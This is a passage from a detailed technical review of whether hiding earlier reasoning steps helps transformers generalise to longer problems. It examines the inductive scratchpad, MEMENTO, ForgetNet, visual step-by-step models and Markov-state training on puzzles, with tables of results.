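A study of much larger models suggests that information from deleted text can have a considerable effect. In *MEMENTO*, Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained language models to divide their reasoning into blocks and write a short summary after each one. Once a summary is complete, the model can no longer attend to the block, but it keeps the summary's keys and values, which it computed while the block was still visible.

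The researchers tested an 8-billion-parameter version of the Qwen3 model on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. It solved 66.1% with the old keys and values. When the software recomputed them from only the prompt and the summaries, accuracy fell to 50.8%, even though the text of the summaries stayed the same. Some of this drop may have come from a mismatch with training, because the model had trained with the old keys and values rather than recomputed ones.

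In a second, more direct test for hidden information, Kontonis and colleagues inserted a random five-digit number into one block of reasoning, then trained a small network to recover the digits from the keys and values of the next block's summary. The model wrote that summary when it could no longer attend to the number. The network still got 26.7% of the digits right for the 8-billion-parameter model and 23.0% for a 32-billion-parameter version, compared with 10% for guessing. For a summary that came before the number, the network did no better than guessing, as expected.

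The information must have passed through the summary in between, which the model wrote while the number was still visible. This could also happen in an inductive scratchpad that hid the old states but reused their keys and values. Each written state would look memoryless, but the model could still receive information from states that were meant to be hidden. This extra information seems to have been useful in *MEMENTO*, but in an inductive scratchpad it would mean that the model no longer computes g(Q, s[i]) and that its steps at inference differ from those it learned in training.

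### Could a model learn this without the mask?

A model could also learn to ignore the older states in an ordinary scratchpad. *Iteration Head* (2024) describes a set of weights with which a two-layer transformer would do so. The model computes its current step number by subtracting the position where the input ends from its current position. It then fetches the input token for that step and combines it with the previous state. The researchers also ran experiments to find when this mechanism appears in training.

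So a transformer can represent the memoryless rule without a special mask. But the solution may not carry over to longer problems, since the subtraction would then involve positions outside the training range. Abbe and colleagues note that the work contains no result on length generalisation.

With relative position embeddings, a model could use the same pattern of attention at every step if all states have the same length, because s[5] is then exactly as far from s[4] as s[4] is from s[3]. Abbe and colleagues give three reasons why this would not be enough to solve the problem.

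Each new state is further from the question than the last, so an attention pattern based on distance that finds the right input token at step 3 will miss it at step 10. Putting the question in a separate part of the network and ignoring the positions of the state tokens when they attend to it could avoid this, but then the model would not be able to use a token's place within its state to decide what to look for in the question.

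The model can also still access older states, because most relative positional schemes let a token attend to all the earlier text. Even if each layer limits attention to the previous D tokens, information can travel D tokens further with each layer. In a six-layer model with a limit of 16 tokens, it can travel up to 96 tokens, or about 12 states in the parity format.

The last problem is that no single distance limit gives every token access to all of the previous state and nothing older. Suppose each state has four tokens, and three successive states occupy positions 1–4, 5–8 and 9–12. The token at position 12 has to look back seven places, to position 5, to use the whole previous state. With the same limit, the token at position 9 can look back to position 2, which belongs to the state before the previous one. States of varying length, such as those in the parity example, make this harder.

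Abbe and colleagues did not test these arguments about what relative positions can guarantee in an experiment. The argument about state boundaries is strongest against a model that decides where to attend by distance alone. Attention normally also depends on the content of the tokens, so a model might learn to use the # separators to tell the states apart. The researchers acknowledge that pretraining and a general tendency of attention to favour recent tokens may make a model behave somewhat more inductively. They see relative position embeddings as a useful addition to the inductive scratchpad because the embeddings could help with longer inputs.

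Another possibility is to include START and # in the training text, leave attention unrestricted, and hope the model learns what they are for. Abbe and colleagues consider it "very unlikely" that the model would learn this from a moderate amount of inductive training data. They offer no experiment for this claim either, and they don't say how much data counts as moderate.

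## How much further did models generalise in the original experiments?

Abbe and colleagues tested the inductive scratchpad on the cycle task, parity and addition. On the cycle task, a model trained on paths of 6 steps could follow paths of 12. On parity, models trained on up to 30 bits could handle 50 bits and, in some runs, 55. On addition, models generalised from 10 digits to 18 with one input format and from 4 to 26 with another. Only the cycle experiment includes a full scratchpad, in which all earlier steps stay visible, so it is the best evidence that the inductive format itself makes a difference.

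### Small models and repeated runs

All three experiments used the smallest of the GPT-2-style models from the cycle task, with about 10 million parameters in six layers. The models started from random weights, without any pretraining, and used learned absolute position embeddings. The cycle task had 1,000 possible node names, such as v123, each a single token. In parity and addition, each character was a token.

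Two training runs with the same settings can produce different models because each starts from different random weights, which are set by a number called the random seed. On parity and addition, results varied so much between seeds that Abbe and colleagues repeated each experiment ten times and reported the median accuracy along with the individual runs. From a median, we can conclude only that about half of the runs did at least that well.

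Of the other settings, batch size (the number of examples the model processes before adjusting its weights) had the biggest effect. Larger batches often helped, and the models could not learn some tasks at all with batches smaller than 256.

On parity and addition, the results also depended on two forms of regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, and weight decay pulls the weights towards zero. Too little regularisation can make generalisation worse, but too much can leave the model less certain of each token, which matters here because the scratchpads are long. A parity problem with 50 bits takes about 400 scratchpad tokens. By the formula (1 − ε)^L, an error rate of 0.1% per token would leave about a third of the solutions with at least one mistake.

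For each task, Abbe and colleagues used the settings that gave the fastest and most stable training. Finding these settings took far more computing than the published runs, which took about 200 hours in total, while one search used up to 128 GPUs for three days. They don't say whether accuracy on the longer problems influenced their choice. If it did, the published accuracies would be somewhat better than a developer could expect from a first attempt. The code and exact settings are public, so others can at least repeat the runs.

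### Twice as many steps on a graph of the same size

The cycle experiment used graphs with 24 nodes and 24 edges throughout. The test was the ordinary cycle task with n = 12.

For training, the researchers shortened the paths but kept the graph the same size. When the answer was yes, the two nodes were 6 steps apart on a cycle of 24. When it was no, the starting node was in a cycle of 6, and the other 18 nodes formed a second cycle. A model that followed the arrows therefore always needed 6 steps in training and 12 in the test.

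One model learned to write the path as a full scratchpad and another as an inductive one. Both formats list the same nodes in the same order. For the small graph from the earlier example, leaving out START and the end token, they are:

- full scratchpad: `a>x>q>a;0`
- inductive scratchpad: `a#x#q#a;0`

With the full scratchpad, the model quickly reached perfect accuracy on new graphs of the training kind but failed on the 12-step test. The model generalised to the longer paths when it used the inductive scratchpad. An earlier version of the paper reported the same result for graphs of 40 nodes, with paths of 10 steps in training and 20 in the test.

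This is the cleanest of the three tests because little changes between training and test. The question always lists 24 edges, whereas a longer problem usually has a longer input, with positions that didn't occur in training. A failure therefore can't come from an unfamiliar input length. The steps also contain the same information in both formats, so neither model has an easier rule to learn.

The full scratchpad did face two handicaps, though.

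Every training path had exactly 6 steps, so a model that could see the whole path could stop after the seventh node without checking whether it had reached the destination. Abbe and colleagues describe the failure as overfitting to the scratchpad's length and number of steps, which fits this explanation. A model with an inductive scratchpad cannot count the earlier nodes, so it has to learn a stopping rule that depends on the current node and the question. Training on paths of different lengths would have made counting less useful, but the experiment did not test how well a full scratchpad would then have done.

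With the full scratchpad, longer paths also used token positions that never occurred in training. Including punctuation, the answer and the end token, a 6-step path takes 16 tokens and a 12-step path takes 28, so the last 12 positions were new. The inductive scratchpad avoids this problem by resetting positions, so the result reflects both hiding earlier steps and resetting positions.

### From 30 bits to 50

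The parity experiment used the format with a pointer, a bit and a running parity in each state. Abbe and colleagues trained the model for 2,000 iterations on new strings of 1 to 30 bits, with each length equally common and the bits at random places in a row of 60. They then tested it on strings of 30 to 60 bits.

The model generalised well to 50 bits, which required it to write 51 states after training on at most 31. At 55 bits, the outcome depended on the seed. The researchers nevertheless list 55 bits as the inductive scratchpad's result when comparing it with other methods. They count a length as learned if accuracy is above 80% in the median run or in most runs.

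For parity, 80% is a lenient threshold, because a guess is right half the time. A model that computed the correct parity for 60% of the strings and guessed on the rest would score 80%. The result at 50 bits is therefore a better summary of what the model can do reliably.

Almost every step in the test resembles a step from training. Suppose the pointer is at position 41 and the next bit is at position 42. Training will often have included this situation, because even a short string can have bits in those two places. A 50-bit string differs in the rest of the row, which has more bits and fewer blanks. It fills five-sixths of the row, while a 30-bit string fills half. The model needs to ignore all the other bits, and having more of them may make it harder to pick out the right one, as Anil and colleagues found with distractors in ordinary scratchpads.

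### Addition with random spaces

The first of the two addition formats works much like the one for parity. The digits of both numbers and the plus sign keep their order, but there are random gaps between them. For 94 + 31, the input might be:

`94_+_3__1=`

With positions counted from 0, the 9 and the 4 are at positions 0 and 1, the plus sign is at position 3, and the 3 and the 1 are at positions 5 and 8. Each state has a pointer to one digit of each number, the two digits themselves, the carry, and a field for the answer so far. Before START, the model fills the answer field with random characters after a dollar sign.

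| State | From the first number | From the second number | Carry | Answer field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before START | | | | `$xgwg6` |
| s[1] | 4, at position 1 | 1, at position 8 | 0 | `5$xgwg` |
| s[2] | 9, at position 0 | 3, at position 5 | 1 | `25$xgw` |
| s[3] | blank, at position −1 | blank, at position 3 | 0 | `125$xg` |

To write s[2], the model starts from the pointers in s[1], which are 1 and 8, and finds the next digit to the left of each, 9 and 3. With the old carry of 0, these add up to 12, so the new carry is 1. The model puts a 2 at the front of the answer field and drops the last filler character, which keeps the field the same length.

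In s[3], the pointers have moved past both numbers. The first is one place before the start of the input, and the second is at the plus sign. The model writes blanks for the missing digits and puts the remaining carry in front of the answer. The answer is 125, the part to the left of the dollar sign.

Abbe and colleagues trained the model on numbers of up to 10 digits and left room in the input for 30. The median run generalised to 18 digits, and some runs reached 20, which an earlier version of the paper gave as the main result. Longer numbers appeared more often in training, in proportion to their number of digits, but the researchers found that this made little difference.

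The gain is smaller in absolute terms than on parity, which is perhaps unsurprising because at each step the model has to move two pointers, look up two digits, add them with the carry and copy the answer so far. With room for 30 digits, each state is about 46 tokens long, compared with 7 or 8 for parity, so an 18-digit sum takes almost 900 tokens.

### Addition by shifting

The other format removes the search for the next digit. Instead of moving pointers along the numbers, the model moves the numbers. Each number has a dollar sign and some random text in front of it, so 46 + 98 might become:

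`fs$46+ih$98=`

At each step, the model adds the last characters of the two numbers, then moves each of those characters to the front of its number.

| State | First number | Second number | Answer field | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| question | `fs$46` | `ih$98` | `$kckn` | 0 |
| s[1] | `6fs$4` | `8ih$9` | `4$kck` | 1 |
| s[2] | `46fs$` | `98ih$` | `44$kc` | 1 |
| s[3] | | | `144$kc` | |

The first sum is 6 + 8 = 14, so the model writes 4 and carries 1. After the rotation, the last characters are 4 and 9. With the carry, they also make 14, and the model writes another 4. Both numbers now end in a dollar sign, which means no digits are left. The model puts the final carry in front of the answer and stops at 144.

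This method hides even the question once the model has written s[1]. No information is lost, since each state contains a rotated copy of both numbers. Every step therefore has the same form, in which one of the two digits to add is always directly before the plus sign and the other is directly before the equals sign.

The shift method generalised much further. After training on numbers of at most 4 digits, the median run could add 26-digit numbers, and some runs reached 30 digits. This result is the source of Abbe and colleagues' claim, in the abstract, of length generalisation of "up to 6×" on some arithmetic tasks.

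The random text helps to explain how so little training could be enough. Each number has room for 30 digits, so a 4-digit number comes with 26 filler characters. The model has to shift all of them at every step, so it practises copying characters at every position a longer number would occupy. It has little else to learn except how to add two digits and a carry, and 4-digit sums easily cover the few possible combinations.

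The method that generalises further does so by making the input less natural, as Abbe and colleagues acknowledge. Someone has to put each sum into a special form before the model can work on it, and that form helps the model find the digits. The random-space method gives the model less help with this, which may be why it doesn't generalise as far.

### The frame of fixed size

The three input formats for parity and addition each use a fixed number of positions, however long the problem is. Parity uses 60. In the addition format with random spaces, the two numbers and the plus sign share 61 positions, just enough for two 30-digit numbers. In the addition format with shifts, each number has a dollar sign and 30 places for digits or filler.

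None of the tests use new input positions, because the short training problems already use the full input length. A "longer" problem has more bits or digits in an input of the same length and needs more steps.

That is a reasonable way to test whether a model can take more steps, since untrained position vectors would otherwise distort the results. But the frame fixes the maximum input length in advance, so a string of 61 bits wouldn't fit, and a model with a larger frame would have to be trained separately. Abbe and colleagues expect relative position embeddings and pretraining to allow the same gains with fewer formatting requirements, but they did not test this.

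The frame also makes it harder to say what caused the gains. Random gaps make short inputs look more like long ones, and the pointers show the model where to look. Either might also help a model with an ordinary scratchpad. Testing this would require training a second model on the same inputs and states, but with all earlier states visible. Abbe and colleagues report no such baseline for parity or addition, and their plots for these tasks show only inductive scratchpads.

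A fair baseline would take some care to construct. Without a position reset, a full scratchpad for 50 bits would run far past the positions used in training, so the model would probably fail whether or not the visible states interfered. Later researchers have separated these effects with controlled comparisons. The original parity and addition results show how far a model can generalise with the frame, state design, hiding and position reset combined.

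### Comparison with earlier methods

Abbe and colleagues also compared their results with earlier work on parity and addition. They call the comparison rough because the studies used different models, input formats, training data and ways of measuring success.

The most similar scratchpad is in *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic*, by Shen, Bubeck and colleagues (2023). They argued that transformers rely too naively on positions when they learn arithmetic from short numbers, and tried to fix this by changing either the position encoding or how the problem was written. One of their formats for addition was a recursive scratchpad, which resembles the shift method but doesn't mask earlier steps. Models using it generalised from 10 digits to 12 or 13.

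Another approach uses index hints, special tokens that label the digits or bits in a fixed order. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) used them with transformers trained from scratch and reported the first strong length generalisation on parity and addition for such models. Samy Bengio and Omid Saremi, two of the inventors of the inductive scratchpad, also worked on that study.

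With index hints, 54 + 37 = 91 becomes `a5b4 + a3b7 = b1a9`. The labels a and b show which digits belong together, and the model writes the answer from the last digit to the first so that each carry is available when it needs it.

Zhou and colleagues arrived at such formats through a conjecture about when transformers generalise to longer inputs. They expect this to happen if a short program in RASP-L, a language designed to match what transformer layers can do, solves the task at every length. The training data must also be varied enough to rule out even shorter programs that work only on short inputs.

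The table lists the addition results that Abbe and colleagues compare. The last two columns, which are not in their table, show that the ranking depends on how one measures the gain.

| Method | Digits in training | Digits reached | Extra digits | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No position embeddings (*The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*) | 8 | 9 | 1 | 1.1 |
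| Recursive scratchpad (Shen and colleagues) | 10 | 12 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Index hints and reversed answer (Zhou and colleagues) | 40 | 50 | 10 | 1.25 |
| Encoder-only model, relative positions and padded inputs | 5 | 15 | 10 | 3 |
| Index hints and reversed answer, with relative and randomised positions | 40 | 65 | 25 | 1.6 |
| Inductive scratchpad with random spaces | 10 | 18 | 8 | 1.8 |
| Inductive scratchpad with shifts | 4 | 26 | 22 | 6.5 |

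The shift method has by far the highest ratio. Index hints with relative and randomised positions add slightly more digits and also handle the longest numbers. The random-space method has a higher ratio than plain index hints but adds two fewer digits. Ratios favour methods trained on very short numbers, since doubling the length means adding only 4 digits to a 4-digit number but 40 to a 40-digit one. But Abbe and colleagues point out that their models are often much smaller than those in the other studies and that their methods need relatively mild changes to the input.

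They attribute Shen and colleagues' limited gain to the lack of an enforced inductive structure. This is plausible because the two scratchpads are so similar. But the studies differ in more than the mask, so the gap between 12 and 26 digits doesn't measure the effect of masking alone.

The parity results give less support to the idea that masking is essential. Zhou and colleagues' method generalised from 30 bits to 50, depending on the seed, while the inductive scratchpad, also trained on 30 bits, reached 50 to 55.

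Their format would turn the bits 0 0 1 1 0 into `a0b0c1d1e0`, with `+c-d+` as the output. A plus sign means an even number of 1s so far, and a minus sign means an odd number. The model starts at even, switches to odd at the 1 labelled c, and switches back at the 1 labelled d. The labels help the model track its position, much as the pointers do in the inductive version. Abbe and colleagues argue that adding random spaces changes the input less than adding an ordered set of labels.

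The other parity results in the comparison start from 8 bits. A transformer without position embeddings reached 12 bits, and Anil and colleagues' prompted LaMDA model reached 20.

In earlier tests, too, a scratchpad had not been enough by itself. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* compared position encodings with and without scratchpads on mathematical and reasoning tasks, and concluded that the choice of encoding still mattered when the model wrote out its steps.

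Abbe and colleagues also discuss the neural data router, a transformer that reuses the same weights in every layer. On simple arithmetic and nested list operations, it could handle up to three more operations than in training. It performs the operations inside the network, so it needs at least as many layers as a problem has operations. The inductive scratchpad doesn't have this limit because the model makes a new pass through the network for each state. A model with six layers could therefore take 12 steps in the cycle task and write 51 states for parity.

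Later work soon surpassed Abbe and colleagues' addition results. In July 2024, a month after the first version of their paper and before the final one, *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* reported 98% accuracy on 100-digit addition. Other researchers focused on helping the model find the right digit. *Position Coupling* gives digits of the same significance the same position number, so the units of both numbers share one position and the tens another. *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* adds an embedding to each digit that encodes its place relative to the start of the number. Both methods address how to keep track of digits in a number longer than any in training, a problem that Abbe and colleagues' frame avoids.

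## Is it the hiding of earlier steps that helps?

At least five factors might explain the gains that Abbe and colleagues reported: supervised steps, hidden history, the position reset, a stopping signal that depends on the current state, and input formatting that spreads short problems over the whole input. The cycle experiment rules out supervised steps and input formatting, because the full scratchpad had the same steps and the same input. The other three factors changed together. The parity and addition experiments had no full scratchpad for comparison, so all five remain possible there.

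The obvious test is to train two models on the same states and position numbers, and hide the older states from only one of them. This is awkward in text because, if the older states stay visible after a position reset, several states share the same position numbers, and the model can't use those numbers to tell which state is the latest. Two studies avoid this problem because one uses images and the other uses graphs.

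### Drawing the steps

Lotfi and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the inductive scratchpad, trained models to draw intermediate pictures instead of writing intermediate text. In their visual cycle task, the model is given a picture of nodes joined by lines and has to decide whether the lines form one cycle or two. In the first intermediate picture, the rightmost node is blue. Each later picture extends the colouring by one node in both directions, until a whole cycle is blue. If some nodes are still uncoloured then, there are two cycles.

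The inductive version applies the same network repeatedly. The network is a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into 196 patches and treats each patch as a token. From each picture, it computes the next frame, a label (its current answer) and a halt signal. The new frame becomes the next input until the halt signal comes on or the process reaches a maximum number of steps. The latest label is then the answer.

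Nothing else passes from one step to the next. The network doesn't even receive the original picture again, so each frame has to contain the drawing of the graph as well as the colouring so far.

Every picture is the same size, so a graph with more nodes still takes up 196 patches. No new positions appear in the test, so this experiment rules out the position reset as an explanation.

Lotfi and colleagues compared the inductive model with two models that answer in a single pass. The single-frame model draws only the finished sketch. The multi-frame model draws all the frames at once, with a separate output layer for each, so it gets the same supervised frames as the inductive model. They trained every model on 12-node graphs and tested it on larger ones with up to 24 nodes. Guessing gives 50% accuracy.

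| Version | Accuracy on 12 nodes | Average accuracy on larger graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Inductive | 100.0% | 88.2% |
| Inductive, trained only on correct frames | 99.9% | 85.2% |
| Inductive, with a fixed number of steps and no halt signal | 99.9% | 80.9% |
| Multi-frame | 100.0% | 64.8% |
| Single-frame | 100.0% | 64.8% |

The last two rows best show the effect of supervision. Supervising every frame instead of only the last one made no difference on larger graphs, but it did help models learn the training task. In a comparison of model sizes, the single-frame method worked only with 632 million parameters, while the multi-frame method also worked with 307 million and 86 million. So supervised steps seem to make a task learnable without making the solution general, which matches the full scratchpad's results on the text version.

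The halt signal adds about 7 points and the mixed training about 3. If the two effects are additive, an inductive model without either would score about 78%, still 13 points above the multi-frame model.

Those 13 points can't be attributed to hiding earlier steps, because the multi-frame model never receives a frame as input and so has no visible history to compare against. It also makes one pass through the network however large the graph is, while the inductive model makes one pass per frame. Its set of output layers is fixed, and training on 12-node graphs gives it no practice in drawing later frames, since the colouring rule requires at most 7 frames for 12 nodes but up to 13 for 24. A fairer baseline would be the inductive model's repeated network with all the earlier frames as extra input, but Lotfi and colleagues did not report one.

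Hiding the earlier frames also removes very little information in this task, because each frame keeps all the colouring from the frames before it. An older frame would add only the order in which the nodes turned blue. The experiment is therefore good evidence that applying one learned step repeatedly helps, but weak evidence that hiding earlier frames does.

The gaps are larger on the other tasks, but Lotfi and colleagues compare the inductive model there only with the single-frame model, which is a less informative baseline. In the maze task, the model has to decide whether a path connects two cells, and each frame extends the colouring up to ten steps further from the start. Connected cells were 10 to 30 steps apart in training, which takes at most three frames, and usually much further apart in the test. On the harder problems, the inductive model scored 99.8% and the single-frame model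 54.4% for rectangular mazes, and 96.9% and 63.0% for circular ones.

In the pointer task, a handwritten digit selects one row from a grid of small photographs of cars and planes. The model must say whether an odd or even number of photographs in that row show the same kind of object as the first. After training on rows of two to four photographs, the inductive model scored 82.2% on rows of five, and the single-frame model scored 48.6%.

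The inductive model's advantage varied with the task and the model size. On a version of the cycle task with tangled strings instead of straight lines, the single-frame model did better on the smallest of the harder problems. On the ordinary visual cycle task, the gap seemed to shrink when the researchers used a model with 632 million parameters instead of 86 million. They suspect the large inductive model had begun to memorise its training pictures.

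### Learning from imperfect steps

Mixed training, which accounts for the 3 points, addresses a weakness of teacher forcing. Teacher forcing trains the network on correct drawings, but in use the network has to work from its own, which are never quite right. Text tokens cannot be slightly wrong, so Lotfi and colleagues expected this mismatch to matter more for images.

Their remedy trains the network on two steps at a time. The network receives a correct frame and draws the next one, then takes its own drawing as input and draws the frame after that, so half of its training inputs are correct frames and half are its own drawings. The loss compares both drawings with the correct frames. The gradient doesn't flow back through the first drawing, so the network still learns each step separately.

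The method doubles the time of each training iteration, but Lotfi and colleagues found that the models needed considerably fewer iterations. It is simple to apply to a memoryless model because there is only one earlier frame to replace, whereas an ordinary recurrent network carries information from its whole history.

It's less clear that the remedy would help an inductive scratchpad in text, which Abbe and colleagues trained by teacher forcing alone. A slightly blurred frame still shows what the next frame should be, but a state with the wrong parity looks exactly like a correct state from a different problem.

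### A graph network without its memory

Bohde, Liu and colleagues (2024) came closer to isolating the effect of hiding earlier steps. In *On the Markov Property of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, they removed an existing step-by-step model's memory of earlier steps and left the rest of the design unchanged.

The experiments used CLRS-30, a benchmark of 30 classical algorithms for tasks such as sorting, searching, finding shortest paths and matching strings. Each problem is represented as a graph. For example, a list to be sorted becomes a graph with one node per element. The training data include the full state of the algorithm after every step. Models train on problems with up to 16 nodes and are tested on problems with 64.

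The models are graph neural networks, in which every node has a vector and updates it with messages from other nodes. At each step, an encoder turns the current state of the algorithm into vectors, a processor computes one step of the algorithm, and a decoder turns the result into the next state.

In the usual design, the processor also receives its own output from the step before. For node i at step t, its input is

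[x[i,t], h[i,t−1]]

where x[i,t] is the encoded current state and h[i,t−1] is the vector that the processor computed for that node one step earlier. Since h[i,t−1] itself depended on h[i,t−2], it can carry information from any earlier step. But the current state already determines what a classical algorithm does next, so h is redundant. Bohde and colleagues dropped it, which leaves x[i,t] as the only input, and called the result ForgetNet.

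This is a better comparison than the one with the multi-frame model, because both networks work step by step and learn from the same states. ForgetNet scored higher on 23 of the 30 algorithms, and the average of the published scores across all 30 rose from about 73% to about 79%. Each score is a mean over ten training runs.

The largest gain was on depth-first search, which explores a graph by following one path as far as it goes before backing up. The score rose 66.79 points, from 30.33% to 97.12%. Insertion sort gained 25 points and bubble sort 13. Depth-first search raises the average gain considerably. The mean gain over the other 29 algorithms is a little over 3 points.

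The gain on depth-first search also depended on the set-up, so it seems that removing the memory can help enormously, but not reliably. When Bohde and colleagues trained a single processor on all 30 algorithms together, ForgetNet still scored higher than the model with memory on 20 of them, but on depth-first search it led by only 38.5% to 36.4%.

### Why forgetting made training harder

ForgetNet did worse on seven algorithms. The drop was small on most of them, but the score fell from 53.0% to 38.1% on Floyd–Warshall, which finds the shortest path between every pair of nodes, and from 80.3% to 62.2% on a simple string-matching algorithm.

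Bohde and colleagues think the network had trouble in training, not that these algorithms need a memory. Both models work from their own predicted states, even during training. Early on those predictions are poor, so from the second step onwards ForgetNet has to learn the algorithm from wrong inputs, and the errors grow with every step. The model with memory also passes its vectors directly from one step to the next, so a useful training signal can reach the processor even when the predicted state in between is wrong.

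The training curves fit this explanation. On Floyd–Warshall, ForgetNet's training loss stayed higher than the ordinary model's, and the gap was widest at the later steps. If the history were necessary only for longer problems, ForgetNet would have trained normally and then failed in the test.

Teacher forcing avoids this problem in an inductive scratchpad, but it also means the model never trains on its own mistakes. CLRS-30 originally supplied correct states half of the time to keep training stable, and later researchers got better results once they could train without them.

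To make training easier, Bohde and colleagues put the memory back behind a gate. The new model, G-ForgetNet, gives the processor the input

[x[i,t], g[i,t]·h[i,t−1]]

Each entry of g[i,t] is a number between 0 and 1 that a small network computes from the current state and the memory. A value of 1 passes the corresponding part of the memory through unchanged, and a value of 0 removes it. The loss includes a penalty on the size of g, so training pushes g toward 0 unless the memory helps. The researchers set the penalty to make up about half of the total loss after 6,000 of the 10,000 training steps. In effect, the network first learns the algorithm with some help from its memory, then learns to run it without that help.

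On Floyd–Warshall, the amount of memory passing through G-ForgetNet's gate fell almost to zero during training, and its final score was 56.3%, better than both other models. Its score on string matching rose to 97.0%. G-ForgetNet beat the ordinary model on all 30 algorithms and beat ForgetNet on 26. It averaged 82.9%, compared with 76.0% for the best earlier method in the comparison.

The study's cleanest test of forgetting may be its comparison of the gated model trained with and without the penalty. Both versions have the same architecture and the same routes for the training signal, but only one is penalized for keeping the gate open. The average was 79.3% without the penalty and 82.9% with it. A penalty can also help by keeping a network simpler, so even this difference may not come entirely from forgetting.

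Depth-first search was the main exception to the success of the gate. Its scores rise steadily as the memory shrinks:

| Access to memory | Depth-first search | Floyd–Warshall |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 30.3% | 53.0% |
| Gate without penalty | 48.0% | 54.6% |
| Gate with penalty | 74.3% | 56.3% |
| None (ForgetNet) | 97.1% | 38.1% |

Any access to the memory seems to have been harmful for depth-first search. The network needed some access while training on Floyd–Warshall, but hardly any by the end.

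These results support the idea that useless information about the past can hurt generalisation. They don't show whether this holds for text scratchpads, because a graph network's memory is very different. It is one vector per node and stays the same size at every step. In a text scratchpad, every older state adds tokens that compete for attention and moves the next state to a later position. Masking removes those tokens, whereas ForgetNet removes a channel of hidden numbers. Neither study measures how masking would affect a text transformer, or how much of masking's benefit a position reset could provide alone.

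### Language models that receive only the current board

A few researchers have since cited the effect of masking in text as established. *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* (2026) is a theoretical analysis of a model that predicts each step from only the context and the previous step. It cites Abbe and colleagues for the claim that masking earlier reasoning can improve length generalisation, but their experiments support this only for masking combined with the position reset.

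Nobody seems to have published a test that masks the earlier steps of a written chain of thought and keeps everything else fixed, including positions. In a related test, Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026, *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*) removed information about the current state from the steps but left the older steps visible. They found that tracking the state explicitly was crucial for generalisation. This confirms that a good state matters, but it doesn't show that the older states do harm.

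The closest test with language models is by Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*. They trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to solve Sudoku, Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets) and Futoshiki (a number puzzle with "greater than" signs) one move at a time. In these grid puzzles, the current board contains everything that matters for the next move.

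Yuan and Xie trained two versions of each model that differed only in the history they received. One received only the current board, while the other also received all the earlier boards and moves. After a short supervised warm-up, both were trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for solving the puzzle. In a separate experiment, Yuan and Xie used only supervised training on correct solutions. The table gives the average success rate on puzzles that were harder than those in training and usually needed more moves.

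| Model and puzzle | Reinforcement learning, full history | Reinforcement learning, current board | Supervised, full history | Supervised, current board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, Sudoku | 71.2% | 77.8% | 33.1% | 45.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | 30.2% | 31.6% | 14.9% | 13.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, Futoshiki | 16.9% | 42.6% | 14.8% | 15.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Sudoku | 57.1% | 56.4% | 19.9% | 14.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Sokoban | 20.4% | 66.9% | 5.5% | 15.8% |
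| Qwen2.5-3B, Futoshiki | 25.2% | 28.3% | 9.4% | 5.0% |

With reinforcement learning, hiding the history helped in five of the six cases, two by a wide margin. Each puzzle had only 100 test problems, so differences of one to three points may be noise. With supervised training, hiding the history helped in three cases and hurt in three. The supervised result is more relevant to the inductive scratchpad, which also learns from correct steps, and it doesn't clearly support the idea that hiding the history is the main cause of the gains.

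Yuan and Xie attribute the difference to the need to explore. A model that learns by trial and error has to try many sequences of moves, and it learns faster if it treats all the sequences that lead to the same board as one case. A model that copies correct solutions doesn't have to search for them. But exploration is probably not the whole explanation. In another experiment, the researchers gave the models an exact measure of how good each move was, which removed much of the difficulty of learning by trial and error. On the harder puzzles, the models that received only the current board still did at least as well as the others in all six cases.

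Giving the model the current board mattered at least as much as hiding the earlier steps. A third version received the starting board and the list of moves, and had to work out the current board itself. After reinforcement learning, it solved none of the harder puzzles in four of the six cases. It averaged about 16% over all six, compared with 37% for the models that saw every board and move, and 51% for those that saw only the current board.

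A model trained with its history visible may also come to depend on it. Yuan and Xie trained Qwen3-4B models on the full history, then tested them with only the current board visible. Success on puzzles of ordinary difficulty fell from 89.1% to 39.2% on Sudoku and from 58.2% to 3.1% on Sokoban. With the history but no current board, the models solved almost nothing. Yuan and Xie conclude that the models rely mainly on the current board, which is fair for Sudoku and Futoshiki but harder to accept for Sokoban.

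The set-up differs from an inductive scratchpad in several ways. The models wrote only their next move, with no chain of thought, because when they reasoned they tended to predict future boards and solve the whole puzzle at once. A separate model worked out the new board after each move, so the solver never had to write a state itself. The version without history also had a much shorter prompt, so even this comparison changes the length of the text and the positions in it along with the visible history.

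## Can models generalise as far with earlier steps left visible?

Hiding earlier steps could help a model generalise, but it isn't necessary for arithmetic. There are at least two ways to get a model to generalise well on arithmetic with the whole history visible. One is to give it position numbers designed for the task, and another is to train it further on its own answers to longer and longer problems. Most other successful methods resemble the inductive scratchpad, because they either limit how far back the model can look or repeatedly replace one state with the next.

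The studies differ in their tasks, models and training lengths, so their scores don't show which method is best. It is more useful to compare what carries the state in each method and what else the model can see.

### Copying a tape

A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer. It has a tape divided into cells, each containing one symbol, and a head that reads one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of a fixed number of internal modes. At each step, a rule uses the current mode and the symbol under the head to determine which symbol to write, whether the head moves left or right, and which mode comes next. Such a machine can carry out any algorithm that a computer can. Since only one cell changes at each step, the tape after each step is almost a copy of the tape before it.

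The scratchpad format in *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* uses this property. Each step is a copy of the last "tape" with a few small edits. For 257 + 68, the tapes are:

`257+68 | 25h+6i(1,5) | 2f+g(1,25) | c+^(0,325) | 325`

The letters a to j stand for the digits 0 to 9 and show where the head is. In the second tape, h and i mark the digits 7 and 8. These add up to 15, so the brackets contain a carry of 1 and the answer digit 5. The next tape drops both digits, marks the 5 and the 6, and adds them to the carry. Every tape contains everything the next step needs, as the states do in Abbe and colleagues' shift method.

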